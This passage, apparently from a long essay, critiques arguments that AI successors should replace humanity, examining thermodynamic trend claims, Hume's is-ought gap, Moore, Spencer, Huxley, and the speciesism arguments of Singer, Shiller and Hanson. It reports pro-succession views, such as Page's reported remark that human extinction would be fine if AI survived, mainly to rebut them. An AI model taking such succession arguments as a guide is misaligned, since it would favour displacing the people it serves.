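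This is good evidence that matter can tune itself to an energy source without natural selection, but the soup was far from alive, since nothing in it copied itself or passed on traits. The mathematician and systems biologist Jeremy Gunawardena told Quanta Magazine that biologists take the origin of life to be the point where such copying begins. Eugene Shakhnovich, England's former undergraduate supervisor, called any claim about biology "pure and shameless speculations". England agreed that his results showed nothing about the first cells or the genetic code. Chemistry World's *Does adaptation lead to a molecular Darwinism?* warns that biologists might see a purpose in fine-tuning that arose without one.

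England also says that driven systems don't always end up dissipating a lot. A singer who hits the right note can make a wine glass absorb energy until it shatters, after which the pieces no longer absorb much energy from the sound. Similarly, in one case Kachman and colleagues found that the particles ended up less able to absorb work than before. Close to equilibrium, a steady state can produce the least entropy possible.

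*Emergence of energy-avoiding and energy-seeking behaviours in nonequilibrium dissipative quantum systems* (Werlang, Matos and colleagues, 2022) shows that the same physics can lead a system to keep absorbing energy or to almost stop, depending on the details of the system. The paper models atom-like systems with three energy levels under a steady beam of light. In one arrangement, the light lifts the system to a high level, from which it can fall either back to where it started or into a third level that the light doesn't affect. It soon gets stuck in the third level and absorbs almost nothing. In the other arrangement, it keeps falling back to the start, so it goes on absorbing light indefinitely.

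An earlier study, *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021), presents the first arrangement as a success for England's theory because the system ends in the state whose history involved the most absorption. Both descriptions are correct, since the system absorbs energy on the way to a state where it stops absorbing. *Drive-specific adaptation in disordered mechanical networks of bistable springs* (2019) explores a mechanical version, in which shaking can destabilise the arrangements that resonate with it, so those that absorb less would last.

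### From driven matter to civilisations

The argument in Beff's notes runs from England's work to a universe that "exponentially favors" energy-hungry futures, and on to smarter civilisations. The physics fails to support it in five places:

1. The exponential advantage comes from one factor in the formula. The other two could cancel it, and nobody knows their values for a planet.
2. The formula rewards a history of absorbing work. It doesn't imply that the absorption will continue, let alone grow.
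3. England's theory describes a system with an outside source of energy and surroundings that take up its heat. The universe as a whole has no known outside source of energy.
4. Dissipative adaptation doesn't explain evolution. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), which England wrote with Nikolay Perunov and Robert Marsland, stresses that the argument makes no use of copying or natural selection.
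5. Nothing in the formula refers to intelligence, so it can't rank a city above a hurricane that dissipates more.

England did derive a separate result about self-replication. *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019) summarises it as an upper limit on growth. A self-replicator that dissipates more energy can grow faster, while one that is more durable or more organised has a lower maximum growth rate. But the result doesn't imply that self-replicators will grow as fast as the limit allows. By England's own estimate, a dividing *E. coli* bacterium gives off less than six times the minimum heat for its growth rate, so it seems fairly efficient.

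England has since become more cautious about what physics can explain. In *Why Physics Can't Tell Us What Life Is*, published in Nautilus, he argues that people divided the world into living and non-living things long before they knew any physics, and that some properties life depends on can't be derived from first principles.

Efficiency is a more promising link between thermodynamics and minds. Jupiter's Great Red Spot has dissipated energy for centuries without becoming more intelligent, so dissipation alone can't be what sets living things apart. Ueltzhöffer (2020), in *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation*, suggests that the difference is their need to survive on energy left over from other structures. The Sun burns hydrogen, some organisms on Earth live on its light, and others feed on those organisms. Less energy is available at each level, so structures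 there must waste less to survive.

Efficiency in turn requires prediction. Susanne Still and colleagues showed in 2012 that a system responding to a changing environment must waste some energy, and that the minimum waste rises with the amount of information the system stores about its environment that doesn't help predict what comes next. An efficient system therefore can't store much useless information. A later simulation study, *A Drive towards Thermodynamic Efficiency for Dissipative Structures in Chemical Reaction Networks*, suggests that early biochemistry may have been under this kind of pressure.

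If this is right, physics favours prediction in some systems. That falls well short of favouring intelligence, because even a bacterium swimming towards food is making a simple prediction. Ueltzhöffer claims only that, given enough time, such structures have an advantage over having no structure at that level. The pressure is also towards doing more with less energy, so high energy use is an odd sign of an advanced mind.

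### Humanity's entropy against a black hole's

Humanity hardly counts if civilisations are judged by how much energy they turn into entropy. According to NASA, the Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, or about 122,000 trillion watts in total. Humanity uses 19 trillion watts, based on the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2025), which is roughly 0.02% of what the planet turns into heat without us. Even the uninhabited Moon turns more sunlight into heat per square metre than the Earth, because it reflects only about an eighth of the light that reaches it, while the Earth reflects nearly a third.

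Black holes make the comparison far more lopsided. In the 1970s Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking found that a black hole has entropy proportional to its surface area. For a black hole of mass *M*, the entropy in units of *k* is 4π*GM*²/(*ħc*), where *G* is the gravitational constant, *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π and *c* is the speed of light. Doubling the mass quadruples the entropy. *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe* (2010), by Chas Egan and Charles Lineweaver, is the source of the total for all stars given below.

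| Object or process | Entropy, in units of *k* |
|---|---|
| The Sun | 10^58 |
| A civilisation that uses the Sun's entire output for ten billion years and releases it as heat at room temperature | 3 × 10^64 |
| A black hole with the mass of the Sun | 10^77 |
| All the stars in the observable universe | 10^81 |
| The black hole at the centre of the Milky Way | 2 × 10^90 |

A black hole with the Sun's mass has about ten billion billion times the Sun's entropy, and over three trillion times the entropy the civilisation would produce. Someone trying to maximise entropy would therefore do better to look for ways to drop stars into black holes than to promote civilisation.

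Supporters of the thermodynamic argument could reply that they care about energy doing something useful before it becomes heat. That is a much more sensible thing to care about, but the argument then depends on what counts as useful, which entropy can't measure. A joule used to run a hospital produces as much entropy as one used to heat an empty car park, if both end up as heat at the same temperature.

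### Maximum entropy production

Rod Swenson proposed a related principle, that natural processes always follow the available paths that produce entropy fastest, given the constraints. In his example, heat seeps out slowly through the walls of a house in winter, but if someone opens a window, most of it leaves that way. Orderly flows often carry heat faster than disorderly ones, so Swenson thought the principle explained why order keeps arising in nature.

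*Beyond fatalism* (Merlo and Barandiaran, 2024) uses the same example of a house to argue against Swenson. The heat can't open the window, however cold it is outside, and people build houses to keep heat in. Living things likewise store energy as fat or starch instead of burning it at once. Swenson could answer that these are constraints, and that heat still escapes as fast as they allow. But then the constraints need explaining, and the principle doesn't predict them.

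The idea has done better in climate science. In 1975 Garth Paltridge assumed that the air and oceans carry heat from the tropics towards the poles at whatever rate produces the most entropy, and his model gave roughly the right temperatures. A heat flow *F* from a region at temperature *T*₁ to a colder one at *T*₂ produces entropy at the rate *F* × (1/*T*₂ − 1/*T*₁). This rate is zero when no heat flows and zero again when the flow is large enough to make the two temperatures equal, so the maximum lies in between.

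Ralph Lorenz and colleagues reported in 2001 that the principle also fits the climates of Mars and Saturn's moon Titan. Critics reply that the simple version of the principle leaves out a planet's rotation, which affects how its atmosphere carries heat. Even where the principle works, it picks out a best rate of dissipation for given conditions, as Merlo and Barandiaran emphasise, and doesn't predict that dissipation will keep rising. Falasco (2019) found that chemical reactions in models can similarly be most robust against noise at an intermediate level of dissipation.

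The best evidence that living systems maximise energy use comes from ecology. *Closed ecosystems extract energy through self-organized nutrient cycles* (Goyal et al., 2023) models species that each take whatever energy they can. Diverse communities of these species extract close to the maximum possible, about 100 times as much as random collections of species. This suggests that competition can lead a whole system towards high energy use without planning. However, none of the species in the model needs a brain, so the result gives no reason to expect the process to produce one.

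Some writers apply the principle to human society. Merlo and Barandiaran quote the geologist Peter Haff, who doubts that humans can ultimately control the growth of their energy use, and call this outlook "accelerationist fatalism". World energy use has grown almost every year, but physics has not prevented Britain from cutting its own use by about a quarter since 2000 while its economy grew. Britain did this partly by importing goods that other countries use energy to make, but also through better boilers, cars and power stations.

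### Chaisson's energy rate density

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson avoids the problem that stars outshine everything else by dividing power by mass. He calls the result energy rate density and uses it to measure complexity. His figures, converted from ergs per second per gram, rise steadily with the order in which things appeared:

| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| The Sun | 0.0002 |
| Plants | 0.09 |
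| Human body | 2 |
| Human brain | 15 |
| Modern society | 50 |

A human being gives off 10,000 times as much power per kilogram as the Sun. The figures are easy to check, and power per kilogram deserves attention because it puts stars, plants, brains and cities in an intuitive order on a single scale. Chaisson describes the rise in power per kilogram as a general trend with exceptions, and doesn't claim that evolution has a purpose.

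Chaisson's calculation for society is odd, though, because it includes the energy that everyone's machines use but divides by the mass of the people alone. Emily Elhacham and colleagues estimated in *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* (2020) that buildings, roads, machines and other human products weigh about 1.1 trillion tonnes. Including that mass lowers the figure for society to less than 0.02 watts per kilogram, about a fifth of the figure for plants. A power station is surely a working part of society, as a liver is of a body, though Chaisson could reasonably object that a road isn't.

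The measure also gives strange results for individual objects. A mouse uses several times as much energy per kilogram as a person, because small animals lose heat quickly. A half-kilogram hairdryer that draws 2,000 watts scores 4,000 watts per kilogram, eighty times Chaisson's figure for society. Complex systems may often need high energy rate density, but many simple things have it too. As with the Kardashev scale, making computers more efficient does not raise the score.

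### The law of increasing functional information

The newest proposal is based on what systems can do instead of on energy. In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (2023), Michael Wong, Robert Hazen and colleagues, a group of scientists and philosophers, proposed that many systems, living or not, follow the same law: if a system can take many different forms, and those forms undergo selection for some function, its functional information will increase.

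Functional information measures how rare a given level of performance is. If a fraction *F* of all possible forms perform at least that well, the functional information is −log₂ *F* bits. For example, a strand of RNA, a molecule similar to DNA, is a chain of four kinds of unit, so a strand ten units long can have 4^10, or about a million, different sequences. If 1,024 of them stick to a certain molecule at least weakly, that is one sequence in 1,024, so sticking at least weakly has 10 bits of functional information. If only one sequence sticks very tightly, sticking that tightly has 20 bits.

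For minerals, the function is to last. The early Earth had far fewer kinds of mineral than the nearly 6,000 known today, and water, heat and eventually living things created the conditions for new ones. In *Open-ended versus bounded evolution* (2024), Hazen and Wong later tested the law by estimating what fraction of all possible chemical formulas existed as minerals at each of nine stages in the history of minerals. Functional information rose at every stage, as the law predicts, though it may be approaching a limit. Both had helped propose the law, and they tested it on a system whose possible forms are unusually easy to count.

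Nobody can calculate functional information for most systems. For a cell, a biologist would have to know how well every possible arrangement of its molecules would work. The answer also depends on which function the biologist picks. When Thomas Ray's simulated parasites lost their copying code, their functional information went down if the function is copying themselves unaided, and up if it is exploiting their neighbours.

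The law's conclusion also follows largely from its condition. If forms that perform better survive more often, it isn't surprising that performance improves. The proposal may still be useful, because it identifies selection where people hadn't thought to look for it, such as in the formation of minerals. But it applies to whatever function selection favours, and it gives no reason to expect that function to be intelligence. Minerals have been gaining functional information for more than four billion years without becoming intelligent.

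## Does a trend in nature tell us what to do?

There is only weak evidence that evolution tends towards intelligence or that the laws of physics make this more likely. Even if both claims were true, successionists would still have to explain why anyone should help the trend continue. A doctor can know how a disease will develop if untreated and still try to stop it.

### Hume and the missing premise

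David Hume, in Book III, Part I of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), complains that moral writers habitually start with claims about what is the case, for example about God or human affairs, and then suddenly move to claims about what people ought to do. Hume wants them to explain how an "ought" can follow from premises that contain only "is", which seems to him "altogether inconceivable".

His complaint is about logic. In a valid argument, nobody can accept the premises and reject the conclusion without contradiction. But two people could, without contradicting themselves, agree on every fact about the history of life, from the first cell to the latest AI model, and still disagree about whether machines should inherit the Earth.

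The philosopher Arthur Prior noted in 1960 that logic allows trivial exceptions to the rule that facts alone can't imply duties. For example, "grass is green" implies "either grass is green or people ought to build an AI successor", because an either-or statement is true whenever one half is true. But to derive the duty from that statement, someone would first have to show that grass isn't green.

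Ordinary advice often skips the same step. "That ladder is broken, so don't climb it" leaves out the premise that you don't want to fall, and nobody minds because everyone accepts that premise. In the trend argument, the missing premise is what people disagree about.

One of Hume's examples fits Moravec's family analogy well. An oak drops an acorn, and the sapling grows until it overtops and kills its parent. As when a man murders his father, the offspring destroys the parent that produced it, yet nobody thinks the sapling did wrong. Hume concludes that reason can't find the wrongness in the relation between parent and offspring, and that it comes from how people feel about the act. Many philosophers reject that theory, and Hume is too quick to dismiss the fact that a murderer chooses to kill. But "the offspring outgrew the parent and took its place" is true of a sapling, a murderer and a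 daughter who inherits the family firm, so calling machines our children doesn't show which of these they would resemble.

Hume also points out that "natural" can mean "not miraculous", "not unusual" or "not artificial", and that none of these senses separates virtue from vice. People who call AI the natural next step can hardly mean that AI is common or that nobody made it. They could mean that it is consistent with the laws of nature, but so is a worldwide ban on AI.

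### Spencer and Huxley

Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", thought we could derive much of ethics from evolution. He called behaviour more evolved when it was better suited to its ends and so supported more life. He measured life by its fullness as well as its length. An oyster may live longer than a cuttlefish, but the cuttlefish does far more in the time it has. Spencer thought the most evolved behaviour was that of people in a permanently peaceful society, who pursue their own aims without hindering anyone else and often help one another.

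Spencer's ethics gives little support to the idea that machines should push humanity aside. He thought conduct became more ethical as it stopped requiring people to injure one another. By that standard, machines that shared the solar system with humans would be more evolved than machines that wiped them out.

The biologist T. H. Huxley had defended Darwin in public for over thirty years when he attacked evolutionary ethics in a lecture at Oxford in 1893. He hadn't changed his mind about the science, though Andrew Seth wrote in *Man's Place in the Cosmos* (1893) that the lecture sounded like a recantation coming from such a champion of evolution. In *Evolution and Ethics*, Huxley accepts that evolution probably explains where moral feelings come from, but adds that it explains immoral feelings equally well, so thieves and murderers "follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". The evolutionary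 origin of these feelings therefore doesn't show which of them we should act on.

Huxley blames much of the confusion on the word "fittest", which suggests "best". If the northern hemisphere grew cold enough, he says, the fittest plants might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red. They would survive because they suited the cold, but nobody would call them better than an oak wood. If an AI took over the Earth, that would likewise show only that it suited the conditions of the 21st century, such as cheap electricity and heavy investment.

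Huxley then goes further and says society makes moral progress by combating the cosmic process. Evolution lets the fittest survive, whereas the aim of ethics is "the fitting of as many as possible to survive". This is an attractive ideal, but the cruelty of nature doesn't prove it. If nature has no moral authority, people have no general duty to oppose it either, and parents who love their children needn't worry that they are following an evolved instinct. Huxley also exaggerates when he says goodness is in all respects the opposite of what succeeds in the struggle for existence, since animals that cooperate often do better than those that don't.

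Leslie Stephen replied within months, in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence*, that humanity might well lose a fight against the cosmos. If humanity couldn't win, it would have no duty to win, but its defeat wouldn't show that the other side was right. Likewise, a forecast that AI will win is no reason to help it.

### Moore and the meaning of "good"

A successionist might try to close Hume's gap by defining "good" as "further along the path of evolution". The conclusion that the trend is good would then need no extra premise.

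The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore argues against this kind of reasoning in *Principia Ethica* (1903). In the first chapter, he takes any proposed definition of "good" and asks whether the thing it describes is good. Someone can understand both terms and still wonder whether a more evolved creature is better, whereas someone who asks whether a bachelor is unmarried hasn't understood the word "bachelor". Philosophers call this the open-question argument. Moore concludes that goodness is a simple quality that nobody can define in other terms, just as nobody can define yellow for a person who has never seen it. He calls the mistake of identifying good with some other notion the "naturalistic fallacy".

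People often confuse Hume's point with Moore's, but a philosopher can accept Hume's and reject Moore's. Hume's point is about inference, and a successionist can answer it by stating and defending a value premise. Moore's is about meaning, and is supposed to stop the successionist from making that premise true by definition.

Moore uses Spencer as his example of a philosopher who bases ethics on evolution. In the second chapter, *Naturalistic Ethics*, he accuses Spencer of proving only that some conduct is more evolved and then claiming to have proved it more ethical. But he also finds a bridge premise in Spencer's book, that life is good when it brings more pleasure than pain. With that premise, the degree of evolution is at most a sign of goodness, and not a very reliable one. Suppose a hundred people each have four units of pleasure, and ten other people each have fifty. The hundred have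 more life, but the ten have more pleasure, by 500 units to 400, so someone who values pleasure should prefer the smaller population. For the same reason, a galaxy crowded with machines that barely enjoyed their lives could be worse than a smaller population that enjoyed life much more.

Moore also doubts that evolution deserves the respect people give to laws of nature. Natural selection is such a law, because it describes what will happen whenever certain conditions hold. But the rise from simple creatures to humans is only something that happened on one planet where the conditions were right. Under other conditions, the same law would lead to simpler creatures or human extinction. Moore thinks people admire evolution because they mistake it for a law of nature, and admire laws of nature partly because they think this pleasing process is one.

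### Naturalists who reject Moore's argument

Moral naturalists think that goodness is a natural property that people can investigate much as they investigate health. Many of them think, with good reason, that Moore's argument fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* notes that he didn't distinguish the concept of goodness from the property, and two concepts can pick out the same property without anyone realising it. In 1700, someone who knew what "water" meant could still wonder whether water was a compound of two gases. The question was open, and the answer was yes. Goodness might similarly turn out to be a natural property, even though we couldn't learn this from the meaning of the word "good".

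This is probably enough to show that the open-question argument can't rule out naturalism by itself. But it doesn't show that goodness is identical to progress towards greater intelligence, as successionists need. Chemists had to show that being a compound of hydrogen and oxygen explains how water behaves. A naturalist would likewise have to show that identifying goodness with this progress explains the moral facts people are surest of, such as that torture is bad. That seems hopeless, because a torturer could be very intelligent, and his victim's pain would be bad even if it had no effect on anyone's intelligence.

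Moral naturalists have more promising candidates for what goodness is, such as whatever meets the needs of people and other animals or helps them live together. If one of these is correct, replacing eight billion people who want to go on living looks bad from the start. So moral naturalism could be true and the trend argument still wrong.

### The complete argument

With its missing premise restored, the trend argument looks like this:

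1. Evolution, or the universe, tends towards greater intelligence.
2. AI successors would continue this trend better than humans would.
3. People ought to do whatever best continues the trend.
4. Therefore people ought to build AI successors and let them take over.

The fourth statement follows from the first three, so Hume would have no objection to the logic. The argument now depends on whether the third statement, the bridge premise, is true. A more modest version, that people have *some* reason to continue the trend, is easier to believe but supports much less, because better reasons can outweigh it, as they usually outweigh the reason people have to eat cake.

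The bridge premise also singles out one trend among many. A comment under Beff's notes describes a doctor who leaves a woman's cancer untreated so that nature can recycle her body. Organisms have been dying and feeding other organisms for billions of years, far more regularly than they have been getting cleverer. If being a trend were enough to give something authority, the doctor would have a strong case for withholding treatment.

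A defender of Beff could answer that the "will of the universe" means the growth of life and civilisation, not everything that happens, and that a doctor serves this growth by keeping people alive. On this reading the doctor should treat his patient, but the defender has picked out a trend that seems worth serving and still has to explain why it is. The reading also gives the doctor an odd motive, because he should treat the patient even if she is retired and unlikely to add anything to civilisation's intelligence.

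The heat death of the universe is an even larger trend. Stars are using up their fuel, and new ones will stop forming in about 100 trillion years. If physicists' usual picture is right, the universe will eventually run out of free energy, which life and thought require. This is far better established than any cosmic tendency towards intelligence, but nobody thinks we should hasten it.

Heat death is particularly awkward for effective accelerationism. Beff's notes start from the claim that the universe favours turning free energy into entropy, and heat death is the end state of that process. He could fairly reply that he wants civilisation to get as much "utility" as possible out of the energy first. But stars radiate almost all their light into empty space, so a civilisation that wanted to keep thinking for as long as possible might try to put them out and save the fuel. It would be resisting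 the thermodynamic trend for the sake of something it valued more.

The bridge premise therefore needs a reason to single out intelligence. The three main candidates are that the universe has a purpose people must serve, that the trend has a good record, and that intelligence is good in itself.

### A universe with a purpose

Thomas Nagel, an American philosopher and atheist, argues in *Mind and Cosmos* (2012) that the standard Darwinian account can't explain why there are conscious beings, or beings who can recognise what is true and good. Lott (2014) writes in *Explaining Value* that, on Nagel's proposal, value itself would be the goal that explains why living things appeared and evolved.

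According to an article in Law & Liberty, Nagel wants teleology without intention, meaning laws of nature that lead towards certain results although no God or anyone else planned them. An ordinary physical law determines how likely each next state is, given the present one. A teleological law would make some states likelier than they would be under ordinary laws alone, because they lie on the way to something such as life or consciousness. If two chemical reactions were equally likely under ordinary laws but only one led towards living cells, a teleological law would make that one happen more often. Nobody has found such a bias, although it could be very hard to detect.

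Nagel describes each of our lives as part of the universe "gradually waking up and becoming aware of itself", which sounds a lot like Kurzweil. But for Nagel the universe is already awake in every person alive, so people are much more than a means of waking it. A law that made minds likely to appear wouldn't imply that existing minds should make way for new ones. Nagel also thinks that reasons have an authority that doesn't come from evolution. Even if he knew where the universe was heading, he would still have to think about what is good to decide whether replacing people would be good.

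A successionist could still use his view to argue that if the universe tends to produce beings that recognise value, an AI with better moral judgement than ours might be the next such being. That would be a reason to want a wise AI, provided machines can be conscious. But such an AI would presumably also recognise the value of the people already here.

In *Purposeful universe*, Philip Goff, a philosopher at Durham University, argues for cosmic purpose from physics. He points out that life is possible only because certain numbers in physics fall within very narrow ranges. One of them governs how fast the expansion of the universe accelerates. If it had been somewhat larger, matter would have flown apart before stars could form, and if it had been negative, the universe would have collapsed almost at once. Goff puts the odds of getting all the right numbers by chance at less than one in 10^136,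 and concludes that the universe is probably directed towards life.

With odds like these, a person's initial scepticism hardly matters. Suppose someone thought the odds against a cosmic purpose were a trillion to one, and that a purposeful universe would be certain to have the right numbers. After learning about the fine-tuning, that person should think the odds in favour were at least 10^124 to one. But nobody has seen other universes and counted how often each number comes up, so it isn't clear what the 10^136 measures.

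Many physicists suggest instead that there is a huge collection of universes with different numbers, and that we naturally find ourselves in one that allows life. Goff compares this to walking into a casino, seeing a woman on an amazing winning streak and deciding that the casino must be full. More players would make it more likely that somebody was winning, but not that this particular woman was. Philosophers still dispute whether the comparison is fair, since no one could have walked into a universe without life.

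Even if Goff is right that the universe has a purpose, it doesn't follow that people must serve it. A couple might have a daughter so that she can run the family farm, but she is still free to become a dentist. A farmer raises a turkey to be eaten, and this gives the turkey no reason to cooperate. Moore thought that defining good by some reality beyond experience was the same fallacy as defining it by evolution, and we can still ask whether the universe's purpose is a good one.

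Goff's view of individual rights would forbid a superintelligence from removing humanity to make room for something better. He rejects the traditional all-powerful God because such a God would have no right to let people suffer for the sake of some greater good, just as a doctor has no right to kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Goff writes that nobody may infringe individuals' rights, "no matter how powerful and cognitively sophisticated". His view would allow a peaceful succession to which everyone agreed, but it wouldn't require one.

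In an interview with the Templeton Foundation, Goff says the purpose of the universe is probably still unfolding, which means AI could have a part in it. He also calls any definite statement about that purpose very speculative. He advises fighting for justice and improving ourselves spiritually, in the hope that this helps.

Nagel and Goff also reverse the trend argument by treating value as evidence of a cosmic direction. Goff thinks that physical constants suited to life need explaining because life has objective value, whereas a universe of nothing but hydrogen would be no great surprise. Nagel starts from the belief that some things really are good and asks what kind of universe could have produced beings who know it. A successionist who then used that cosmic direction to prove what is valuable would be arguing in a circle.

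### A trend with a good record

The second candidate is that the rise of intelligence has brought friendship, music and medicine, so more intelligence will probably bring more good things. People reason the same way when they go back to a restaurant they liked. The argument avoids Hume's gap between facts and values because "friendship is good" is already a value claim.

Moore sees no fallacy in believing that evolution has been progress on the whole. But he says it doesn't follow that everything about the later stages is better. The process that produced music also produced toothache and the malaria parasite. To decide which parts are better, we have to work out what is good, and once we have done that, we have little need of evolution as a guide. Even if following a trend usually leads to something good, we should still stop when it leads to harm.

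AI may differ from earlier stages in the respect that matters. As animals became more intelligent, they also seem to have gained richer feelings and closer attachments, so their history can't show how much of the good came from intelligence alone. Nobody knows whether AI has feelings at all, so the good results of earlier stages are weaker evidence that handing the future to AI would turn out well.

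The people who judge the trend to be good are among its winners. Neanderthals, who died out about 40,000 years ago as our species spread across Europe, might have judged its most recent part less favorably. If AI replaced us, we would be in their position. The trend's past benefits to winners are a reason to want to be one, but they give the losers very little reason to make way.

### Intelligence as good in itself

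Some successionists would say that none of this is necessary, because intelligence is simply good. Verdon calls it "the ultimate good", and Kurzweil has tentatively described its spread as an end in itself. This premise would single out intelligence from everything else that increases. But it also makes the trend irrelevant, because the premise would be just as true if intelligence had declined over time.

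Moore tested whether something is good in itself by imagining it existing quite alone. Suppose a computer on a dead planet solved harder and harder problems for a billion years, feeling nothing, and nobody ever read the answers. A few people might find this valuable, but many would see no point in it. If the computer were conscious and delighted in every discovery, the planet would seem a much better place, even though the computer would be no more intelligent. So for most people, much of the value probably lies in the delight.

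Even someone who sees great value in the unconscious computer would need a further argument for replacing humanity with it. Music may be good in itself, but nobody should kill a violinist to get another symphony. An advocate of replacement would have to show that the value of machine intelligence outweighs the loss of humanity, and that the universe couldn't have both.

Moore readily accepts that evolution can still help to show what is possible and how to bring it about. The history of life proves that ordinary matter can become intelligent without anyone designing it. In 1950 that was perhaps the best reason to think that machines could become intelligent too, but engineers now have the machines themselves as evidence.

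### What the gap leaves open

Because of the gap in the trend argument, de Garis and Beff haven't given enough reason to think it would be good for AI to succeed humanity. That doesn't show the succession would be bad, since a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. A man who believes that the Earth is round because oranges are round is right about the Earth. De Garis and Beff could complete their argument by defending one of the bridge premises, or they could drop the trend and argue directly from the value of the lives that AI minds might lead.

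They could also say that every argument about values has to start from something unproven. Nobody can prove from facts alone that pain is bad, yet almost everyone believes it. Perhaps "greater minds ought to exist" is a starting point of the same kind. This is a fair reply, and Hume's gap can't refute it. But people trust a starting point partly because it holds up in particular cases. "Pain is bad" mostly holds up, although some pains are worth bearing for the sake of something else. "Continue the trend" fails in the case of cancer, because a tumor's growth is a natural trend that we ought to stop.

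Opponents of successionism need a bridge premise too. Some say that replacing humanity would be unnatural, or that evolution made every species try to survive. These claims about nature don't by themselves show what people should do. If humanity ought to continue, the reason must be something good about people's lives or something people owe one another.

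## Is it prejudice to want humanity to continue?

In April 2026, Elon Musk testified in Oakland, California, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had co-founded. He said the company exists because Larry Page insulted him. According to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026), Musk described a 2015 conversation in which he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. In the testimony quoted in Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Page replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. Musk had an interest in winning the case, and Max Tegmark's account of the argument includes the insult but not the remark about extinction.

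The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, in a leaflet against experiments on animals. The philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975), which defines it as a bias towards the interests of one's own species and compares it to racism and sexism. Singer thinks similar interests should count equally, whoever has them. In his view, a pig's pain matters as much as an equally bad pain in a child, but pigs don't need the vote because they have no interest in voting.

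This principle extends easily to machines. If your oldest friend broke her arm and the X-ray showed that she had always been made of silicon, it would be cruel to stop caring whether she was in pain. What a mind is made of doesn't seem to matter in itself. Species, like race, is largely a matter of ancestry. If a machine could suffer, hope and love as people do, ignoring its interests because it wasn't human would look like the same mistake as racism.

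Some AI researchers go further and think a "reprehensible mind virus" makes people favour humans over AI, according to Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, whom Landymore cites in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. Lanier thinks that few people believe this, but that those who do hold influential positions. Singer's principle doesn't support their view, because it gives the interests of AIs equal rather than greater weight, and it doesn't settle whether anyone should create AIs.

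### Shiller's case for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that people should create artificial minds and then let humanity die out. He assumes that we will be able to build minds with any trait that matters morally, including consciousness, and that we can fairly easily leave out human failings such as cruelty and ageing. He then relies on the principle that if we can greatly improve the well-being of future generations with comparatively little sacrifice, we should, even if this changes who they are.

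The last clause matters because large decisions affect who is born. A climate policy changes where people live and whom they meet, so a century later the people alive are not those who would have been born under a different policy. If the policy was careless, none of them could complain that a better one would have improved their own life, since under that policy they would never have existed. Most people still think it would be wrong to leave them a ruined planet. Shiller argues that if we have reason not to make the future worse, we also have reason to make it better.

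Suppose the land and energy that support one person with a well-being of 50 could support ten artificial beings with a well-being of 90 each. Replacing the person with them would raise total well-being from 50 to 900 and the average from 50 to 90. Shiller concludes that "the good and decent thing" would be for humans to have artificial children instead of biological ones. He rules out forcing this on anyone, leaves open whether it is a duty, and suggests that each human generation could be much smaller than the last.

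He thinks the last humans needn't be lonely, because they would have their artificial offspring for company. Danaher supports this part of the case in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, arguing that such offspring could make people's lives more meaningful, partly by providing a "collective afterlife" of human-like lives that continue after our own. But people could get this benefit while also having human children.

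Shiller's argument from resources is weaker than it looks because he considers only the Earth. A civilisation in space would gain almost nothing from our absence. He also accepts that a small number of humans might remain for diversity.

His ban on force creates another difficulty, because humans will probably survive if nobody is forced to stop having children. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the last, and eight billion people would dwindle to one after about 33 generations, or a thousand years. Everyone would have to cooperate for that whole time. The Amish, who have large families, double their numbers roughly every twenty years, and a few such groups would be enough to keep humanity going.

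### Hanson's descendants

The economist Robin Hanson thinks loyalty to our own kind should lead us to welcome AI. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he argues that people instinctively fear AIs as rivals, though AIs are "literally our descendants". Like Moravec, he treats culture as an inheritance. He counts anything in us that shapes how our descendants behave as a gene, so in his view AIs that learn friendship, music and law from us carry our genes.

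Hanson compares opponents of AI to someone who wants to stop people from leaving Earth because those in space would eventually outnumber those at home and might kill them. He thinks this fear is a mistake, since no space people exist yet and both groups would be our descendants. But a grandmother who expected the colonists to kill the grandchildren who stayed behind would have good reason to object. Hanson allows for some hostility from people whose own descendants would be less suited to space, and in the case of AI, that exception covers everyone who has human children.

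He defends his use of the word "descendant" in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, where he says even a novel, or a pebble hit by one you kicked, is technically a descendant. He thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit most from us, most need our support, do least harm to our other descendants and are most likely to spread. An AI that pushed our children aside would do badly on the third criterion. A reader pointed out that people rarely care about descendants as such. They love particular people, and a broader definition of "descendant" doesn't change whom they love.

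Hanson's charge of prejudice depends on a factual claim. As reconstructed in Joe Carlsmith's *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, the argument is that people fear AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to kill, steal and pursue worthless goals, that these expectations are false, and that the fear is therefore arbitrary favouritism. If the expectations are true, or people have good evidence for them, the charge fails, just as a bank isn't prejudiced when it refuses a loan to someone who never repays his debts.

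### The argument from our ancestors

*Homo erectus*, an earlier human species, survived for well over a million years. Suppose some of its members had foreseen modern humans and managed to prevent them from evolving. There would have been no poetry or vaccines, and nobody now alive would have been born. Loyalty to *Homo erectus* seems a poor excuse for that, so perhaps loyalty to humanity is a poor excuse for blocking AI. This is a better test than de Garis's story about bacteria, because *Homo erectus* could suffer and had children to care for. The argument has four steps:

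1. It was good that humans evolved.
2. Earlier hominins (the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives) would therefore have been wrong to prevent it.
3. AI stands to us as we stood to them.
4. We would therefore be wrong to prevent AI successors.

The second step doesn't follow from the first, because many good things happen that nobody had a duty to bring about. A couple may believe the world is better with their third child in it, but they would have done nothing wrong by stopping at two. Someone whose grandparents met in a refugee camp can be glad to be alive without thinking that anyone should have started the war that drove them there.

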